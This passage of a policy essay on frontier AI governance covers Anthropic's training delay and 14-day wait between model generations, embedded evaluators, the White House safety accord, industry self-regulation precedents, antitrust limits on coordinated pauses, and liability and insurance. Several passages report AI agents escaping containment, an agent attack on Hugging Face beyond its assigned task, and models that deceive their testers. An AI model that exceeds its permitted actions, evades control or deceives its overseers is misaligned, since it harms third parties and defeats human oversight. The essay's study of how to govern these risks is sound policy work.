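To use the extra time, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began confining the training and use of its most sensitive models to computing clusters that few people can access. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues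 in its internal systems, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Much of this work protects Anthropic's own property, so the company gets some of the benefit.

In this case Anthropic did more than it had promised, since its February policy would not have required a company in a close race to stop. Amodei had also written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the company lost far more by holding back Mythos than by the decision that made headlines.

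Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide whether its security is good enough to begin training. There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would expose it to legal action. It also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

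### Fourteen days between generations

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. It also gives researchers time to study the new model before it contributes to the next one. During the delay, they may use the model for safety and security research if they have found it safe enough for internal use.

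Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait by itself, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition between companies. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Even so, the two figures are a rough guide to how much longer a company will wait if its rivals have to wait too.

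The difference adds up over several generations. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a scenario in which AI needs six more generations to become dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei wanted. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can use its older models to work on the next generation while it waits.

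The rule's exemption for safety work is a weak point. Research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too, and Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety work. A company could do a lot of capability research under the heading of safety while keeping to the letter of the rule.

### Restraint without a referee

Companies sometimes put safety before sales. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model was finished, a release was planned for October, and no law required it to wait. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because no incident forced it. Companies can lose weeks of research or a product launch through voluntary restraint.

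But OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's August pause followed failures in the companies' own training or testing. A company whose agents keep escaping has to repair its systems anyway, so these pauses were partly repair work. The companies also knew that legislators, courts and customers were watching. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do about a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

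A short pause can be enough: if engineers can repair a faulty network filter in ten days, waiting ten weeks gains nothing. The weakness in the September case was that OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, and no outside body had the power to refuse. According to the Associated Press, the company had said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

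On balance, the cases show that self-restraint works for problems a developer recognises and can fix within weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it would work for a problem that might take a year to fix, because the company would have to hold back while its competitors released several generations of models. In Gan's calculation, described earlier, a single developer that slows drastically achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

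### The promise of embedded evaluators

Employees of AI companies raised the question of speed in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei took up the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons for his more urgent tone. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents could do beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

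His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

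Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei expected that step to help with the second, since companies can more easily rely on an agreement if someone inside each company can check its compliance.

Evaluators also need to work inside the company because danger can arise long before a model's release. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that safety depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells monitoring software and has since become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing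 is correct.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on the same day to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. Musk endorsed the much vaguer call to pace development. The signatories of the White House accord later pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but not necessarily to give them the same access as employees.

Anthropic has largely carried out its promise. It began in September with Accenture, a consulting firm, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its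 own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

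METR soon had to use its right to disclose redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern in a race, and arguably a safety concern too, but it means readers must judge the conclusions without most of that evidence.

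OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. It announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in the same week that California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, as ITPro reports. OpenAI presented them as a first phase and said that they supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but lists how far they fall short of an employee's access:

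- The projects are short pilots. Transluce's first one lasts six weeks.
- Assessors cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to.
- METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

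Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the arrangement as a retreat. The terms support their view, though they may hold a grudge. However, Apollo secured an important right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the agreement. A longer second phase could still bring OpenAI closer to what Altman promised.

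Even full access would give evaluators no authority over a company. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had broken its 14-day rule, but it could not make the company wait.

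## What makes an industry agreement hold

Developers could avoid much of the cost of holding back if they all held back together. But each company could then gain by cheating on the agreement, by $25 million in the earlier two-company example. Cartels have the same problem, since each member of a price-fixing ring does best by secretly undercutting the others. Economists know a good deal about why some cartels last and others collapse.

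### Why some agreements last

The penalty for cheating has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If rivals detect half of all breaches, the penalty must be $50 million to cancel a $25 million gain. If they detect one in ten, it must be $250 million. Rivals notice a product launch the same day, but they can't see whether a company has switched off a safeguard during an internal test, so agreements about what happens inside a company need inspectors.

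Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat without a court by dropping the measure themselves. In the example, the cheat gains an extra $25 million in the first round. In every later round it loses the $5 million that each company earns when both take the measure, so five later rounds cancel the gain. If its rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheat gains $50 million, and canceling that takes ten later rounds. This punishment works badly if a developer expects the next model to decide the race, because it has little to lose in later rounds.

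An industry agreement is easier to monitor when the group is small, and few companies can train frontier models. But the group also has to include the rivals that customers could switch to. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly argues that voluntary safety codes are only as good as their weakest link and have no enforcement.

Companies may also keep a promise because they fear a law. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". He adds that the threat of regulation recedes when self-regulation is effective. But if legislators drop a bill as soon as companies sign a promise, they remove one of the companies' reasons for keeping it.

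### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, so one plant's failure hurt every operator. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

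Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. INPO teams, which include engineers from other operators, regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO shows the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a poor inspection can cost an operator money.

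The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, cannot close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company did little until the commission ordered the shutdown. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left.

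Nuclear operators had much less reason to break a safety agreement than AI developers have. In the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, most operators were regional monopolies that could usually recover safety spending through the rates they charged, and a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed to the later improvement in safety, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

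In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress. During the programme's first decade the association did not require outside inspections and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

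In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, cut pollution faster than non-members. They used the toxic releases that US plants must report to the government each year, covering more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Heavy polluters had the most to gain from the respectability of membership, and the programme did not force them to improve.

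Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they estimated that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. Both estimates depend on statistical corrections for the fact that companies chose whether to join. If both are right, the codes seem to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

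### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) prints the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems without anyone intending it.
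2. **Internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. **External auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **Board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers training, when containment matters most and customers have no say. The third layer goes beyond what most signatories had done before. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement to the controls that banks and public companies already use, in which managers are not the only judges of their own work.

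But the accord creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, and it doesn't have to publish the report. The board committee has no instructions for handling a serious problem found by an auditor, so directors could let a release go ahead while engineers fix it. The accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

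The promises had no dates for the first two months. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

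The deadlines are an improvement because they make some breaches visible. In January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But the work due by then is modest. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so xAI, which had specified no outside testing of Grok 4.1, has more to do. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, since auditors are due to start a month before the companies must have minimum standards for them to check. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the White House announced no consequence for missing a deadline.

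| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members, no important outsiders | Yes: all US nuclear operators | No: well over 100 members and many outsiders | Partly: six signatories, no Chinese or European developers |
| Visible breaches | Yes, to other operators, through inspections | No: members reported on themselves | Partly: outsiders can check the dates but not the audits |
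| Penalty worth fearing | Yes: insurance costs and pressure from other chief executives | No | No |
| Repeated dealings | Yes: plants run for decades | Yes | Partly: regular meetings, but one model could settle the race |
| Credible threat of law | Yes: a regulator that could close plants | Weak for the codes themselves | Weak from the White House, stronger from the states |

On this comparison, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Its main advantages over Responsible Care are its small number of signatories and its outside auditor. Its most serious weakness is the lack of a penalty, because the other conditions can't fully make up for that when a company stands to gain billions from getting ahead of its rivals.

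The threat of law is harder to judge. The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. The companies therefore had little reason to expect him to respond to a broken promise with a law, although state legislatures might.

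### Arguments over self-policing

Supporters of the accord expect the market to enforce it. Townhall argues that a company releasing unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and a backlash from investors, while heavy regulation would stifle startups. Those risks existed before anyone signed, so the accord can increase them only if customers and investors learn something new from the audits, and companies may keep the results secret.

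The libertarian Cato Institute also views the accord favourably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and says it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to sanction a company that breaks the accord, even though this power lies outside the accord's text. The FTC can already pursue businesses that deceive consumers, and a false public promise may count as deception. Deception would be easy to show if a company claimed to have an auditor and had none, but much harder if it claimed that its controls were "robust", the word the accord uses. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

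The Brookings Institution published the opposing case before the accord existed. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants some assurance that AI companies will make decisions in the public interest. According to the earlier Brookings article, that assurance would come from a supervised process for writing standards, market rewards for companies that exceed them, and continuing oversight with penalties. The accord has the beginnings of the first, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Elon Musk described those meetings as "generally grading each other's homework". There is no sign yet of the market rewards or of continuing oversight with penalties.

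In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role alongside public oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

The accord can't make an unwilling company comply, as its critics say. It is still worth having, because a company that has already hired an auditor and set up a board committee can comply more cheaply with a later law that requires both. The companies will probably meet the deadlines that outsiders can check, but the access they give auditors will vary far more from company to company.

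### A regulator run by the industry

Someone has to impose the penalties. Every major American frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but Lawfare points out that this industry body lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. In 2026, several people proposed creating a body with all three, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

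Mark Thomas, a law graduate who has written about AI governance, made such a proposal in April. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wanted it to start work before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a similar body reporting to the SEC. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models and wanted to include three or four leading Chinese companies.

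In June 2026, Google published the most detailed company plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Any company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, each member would publish its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would declare to FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Over time, FARO would write common standards, and the audits could then test models against them.

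Under the plan, auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the summaries that companies publish with their models. A company could respond to the findings and plan its repairs before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. These terms protect companies and their secrets, but an auditor who sees only standard documents would have struggled to find the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. Google has also not made clear how far the audits would be compulsory. It compares FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but its own summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes "independent, voluntary audits".

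In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) finds that enforcement is the least developed part of all these proposals. His own design develops it further.

| Plan | Who pays | Who supervises | What happens to a company that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The industry | The federal government | Not worked out |
| Google's FARO | The industry | A federal agency with a veto, possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Penalties not specified; no mention of expulsion |
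| Thomas's design | Providers of computing power, who pass the cost on to users | A new agency built from the federal testing centre, CAISI | Extra tests or monitoring; the agency can impose fines or suspend a model |

Expulsion from an industry body is a serious threat only when a company needs the body's approval to do business, as American brokers generally need FINRA membership to deal with the public. If membership were voluntary, expulsion would free the worst member from the rules. The equivalent of required membership for AI is a ban on releasing models that have failed the tests. Thomas proposes such a ban and would also apply it to models that developers use only internally. Under this proposal, companies could challenge a decision before the board, the agency and finally a federal court.

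Under his design, the supervising agency could also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. That threat would give companies a reason to keep working after the first set of standards, since they would rather draft a rule themselves than have the government write it. They would also have some interest in enforcement, since each wants its rivals to face scrutiny.

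Critics fear that the industry would capture its own regulator. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, observes that companies would help fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He also objects to Google's wish to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", because a regulator that must weigh both may find it hard to delay anything. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, likewise thinks Hassabis's plan would give companies too much influence over how the body operates.

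Thomas tries to answer this through the choice of directors. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and ten from the industry. Developers would elect their representatives jointly instead of getting one seat each, and a new director would need majority support from both groups. This last requirement would keep out people the industry could dismiss as ignorant, but it would also let developers block any candidate they consider too strict. Charging computing providers instead of developers is a sounder protection, because no single developer could threaten to withhold its money.

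A government agency could in principle do the same job without the industry's involvement. Thomas accepts this but argues that Congress will not let civil servants earn the $1 million a year he takes as a benchmark for good AI engineers. His argument is about what Congress will pass, so it is no reason to think that an industry body would be stricter.

### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and it carries criminal penalties. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

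Much safety work should pass that test. Brookings cites a 2014 joint statement by the FTC and the Justice Department, meant to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. The agencies said that such information was "very technical in nature" and unlike current prices or business plans, so sharing it was highly unlikely to reduce competition. The same reasoning applies to warnings about a flaw that affects several AI models, shared methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, and common minimum standards for containment. A standard is riskier if large companies write it and small rivals can't afford to meet it.

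Doubt about antitrust law can deter companies from cooperating even when they would win in court. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may put developers off joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources, even when these are clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the damage is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon. The US antitrust agencies have also withdrawn their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones, according to the Mercatus Center.

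An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk. If three developers agree to release nothing for six months, their customers wait longer for better models while all three go on selling the old ones. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which is something cartels do. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In Gan's model, the slower pace that reduces the danger also maximises the developers' joint earnings, which would give officials a reason to be suspicious.

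Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A court might be more lenient toward developers that agreed to wait until each had repaired a specific security flaw, because that resembles a safety standard more than a ban on competing. No company can be sure of this in advance, and customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

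One developer can still pause by itself, as Anthropic did, or a government can order every developer to wait. Neither requires an agreement between companies that could violate antitrust law. A slowdown that developers agree on among themselves would probably need an antitrust exemption. Thomas suggests that Congress create one for safety coordination. Until it does, he says, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability, and could have the government buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. Companies that didn't follow them would then at least lose government contracts.

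A useful antitrust exemption would have to name delay explicitly. Brookings would permit safety cooperation that does not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity", which covers shared tests but excludes a pause, because a pause reduces output. The exemption would also have to specify which danger justifies a delay, who confirms that the danger exists and when the delay ends, or companies could use safety as an excuse to protect sales of an old model. It should not allow agreements on prices, wages or customers. An agency should approve each agreement before it takes effect and be able to cancel it, and newcomers should be able to join on the same terms. The exemption would also need to cover state antitrust laws, because otherwise a state attorney general could still sue over an agreement that the federal government had approved.

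## Liability, insurance and taxes as alternatives to prescribed measures

Instead of prescribing safety measures, a government can make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause and let each one find the cheapest way to reduce it. When attackers learn to get round a filter, a rule requiring that filter goes out of date, but a developer that pays for the damage has a reason to replace it. In the adoption test above, liability raises s, the developer's share of the harm. Taxes make developers pay for danger before any accident happens, and subsidies lower the cost of a measure.

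### Liability or rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works best when companies know more than the government about a risk and can pay for the harm, and when victims are likely to sue. The fourth consideration is administrative cost, which often favours liability because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. The table applies these considerations to three dangers from frontier AI.

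| Consideration | Misuse by customers | Theft of weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | The developer about how people use its model; the government about terrorists and spies | The developer about its defences; intelligence agencies about foreign thieves | The developer, though its knowledge is poor too |
| Whether the developer can pay | Yes for most fraud, no for a pandemic | Depends on what the thief does with the copy | Yes for a break-in, no for a global disaster |
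| Whether victims will sue | Often not, because they may not know which model the attacker used | Rarely, because a stolen copy can run anywhere | Only if someone traces the agent |
| Administrative cost | High for courts if thousands of people each lose a little | Low for inspectors, with few developers to visit | High for courts, which would need experts to reconstruct what the agent did |

Shavell concludes that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. By that standard, liability could deal with a chatbot that helps a fraudster or an agent that damages a website, but direct rules would be more appropriate for a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

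Governments can also combine liability with regulation. In Shavell's 1984 paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the combination generally works better than either tool alone because regulators know too little about the risk and some companies escape paying for harm. A rule can set a minimum, and liability can give a developer a reason to do more when it knows of a danger that the regulator has missed.

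### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law expects. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as blasting.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that strict liability and negligence can produce the same precautions. Suppose that spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident to p(x), and that an accident causes harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the developer bears that total, so it chooses the best level. Under negligence, if courts require the same level, the developer meets it to avoid paying for accidents.

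Negligence and strict liability differ in how much dangerous work they allow. Suppose a developer expects to gain $3 million from an experiment with a risky model. Proper precautions cost $2 million, and even with them the experiment causes $4 million of harm on average. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, pays nothing for accidents and gains $1 million. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay the $4 million, so it would cancel the experiment. Canceling is better because the precautions and harm together cost $6 million, twice what the experiment is worth.

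Courts also need more information under negligence than under strict liability, because they must decide how much care was reasonable. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, in practice they look at what the rest of the industry does. If every developer tested its agents in leaky environments, a court might find that reasonable. Strict liability avoids this problem and also covers precautions that a court would struggle to observe, such as how attentively staff read alerts.

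The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, and his *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite and a pet tiger, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. If people pay that cost through the price of AI products, the objection applies more to customers than to third parties such as Hugging Face.

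Strict liability could also make potential victims careless, since they would expect compensation. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to victims who neglected reasonable precautions. A website owner who ignored a known security flaw might then receive no compensation. This would partly address OpenAI's suggestion that Australian organisations should protect their sites better.

### A company smaller than the harm

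Neither rule works properly when an accident would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and an accident would cause $100 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $1,000m | $100m |
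| Basic | $50m | 0.4% | $450m | $90m |
| Full | $200m | 0.1% | $300m | $210m |

Society does best with full precautions, but the developer chooses basic ones because it can lose at most $10 billion. Under strict liability, it would need $50 billion in assets before full precautions became its cheapest choice. Under negligence, $37.5 billion would be enough, because a developer that meets the standard owes no damages. Shavell makes the same general point, that negligence can still induce adequate care when the gap between assets and harm is somewhat larger.

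Courts can narrow this gap by also holding liable a richer party that has some control over the developer. An investor that would have to help pay damages has a reason not to fund a reckless project. Legislatures can require insurance, and they can threaten managers with prison, which bankruptcy does not prevent.

### Charging for a near miss

Courts can award punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the harm it caused. Shavell recommends them when injurers often escape liability. If a company pays for only one in five of the accidents it causes, damages of five times the harm restore its incentive to prevent them. The multiplier should apply to companies that hide accidents. Applying it to a developer that reports its own agent's break-in, as OpenAI eventually did with Medicare, would punish the developer for reporting.

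Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to account for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Courts would impose them in what LawAI, a legal research institute, calls "near miss" cases, where the same kind of danger causes a smaller accident. Suppose an escaped model causes $10 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such escapes would cause $1 trillion. The average escape then carries $1 billion of catastrophic harm, which the court could add to the $10 million. A developer that expected such judgments would have a reason to prevent escapes before one caused more damage than it could pay for.

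Punitive damages are the most direct way to deal with a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for, but setting them requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can do well. Forecasts of AI catastrophe range from a few per cent to 75%, and a court would need a much narrower estimate for one particular kind of accident. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises Weil's paper, adds that current American law greatly limits punitive damages, so courts or legislatures would have to change the law.

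Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. They might block agents from public websites but do nothing about a model that deceives its testers. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of the same summary, and therefore wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Courts would also have no near miss to punish if the large danger produced no smaller accidents first.

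Liability also depends on someone suing. Hugging Face decided not to, though it might have if it could have claimed many times its losses. But Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would leave less for the victim and weaken the incentive to sue.

### What insurers can add

Insurance can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm only if its efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. It can charge careless clients more, inspect them, or refuse cover until they take a precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. Compulsory insurance also helps when a company is too small to pay for a disaster. Bankruptcy would cap that company's loss, but with insurance it pays for the risk every year through its premiums.

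*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies conditions that make insurers more effective:

- **Rare disasters that hurt third parties.** Insurance seems to have reduced large oil spills and tank leaks, but it has sometimes increased routine pollution.
- **A specialised insurer, or one that its policyholders own.** American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by the results.
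- **Little competition between insurers.** An insurer that pays to make a client safer can otherwise lose that client to a cheaper rival.
- **Large policies.** An insurer can learn from small claims as they arrive, but it can't afford to learn from a $2 billion one.
- **Clear liability.** Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law says who has to pay.

Frontier AI did not meet these conditions at the end of 2025. Insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. But insurers were adding exclusions for AI, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, was preparing a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. Existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout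 concludes that the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Trout tests whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments rest on figures from early 2025, when Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Anthropic took in eight times that in the first half of 2026 alone, so it could probably absorb a larger loss now.

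This finding led Trout to abandon an earlier view that inability to pay was the industry's main problem. Trout now gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and the small reward for safety research that rivals can copy. The argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but it does not show that any developer could pay for a $1 trillion one.

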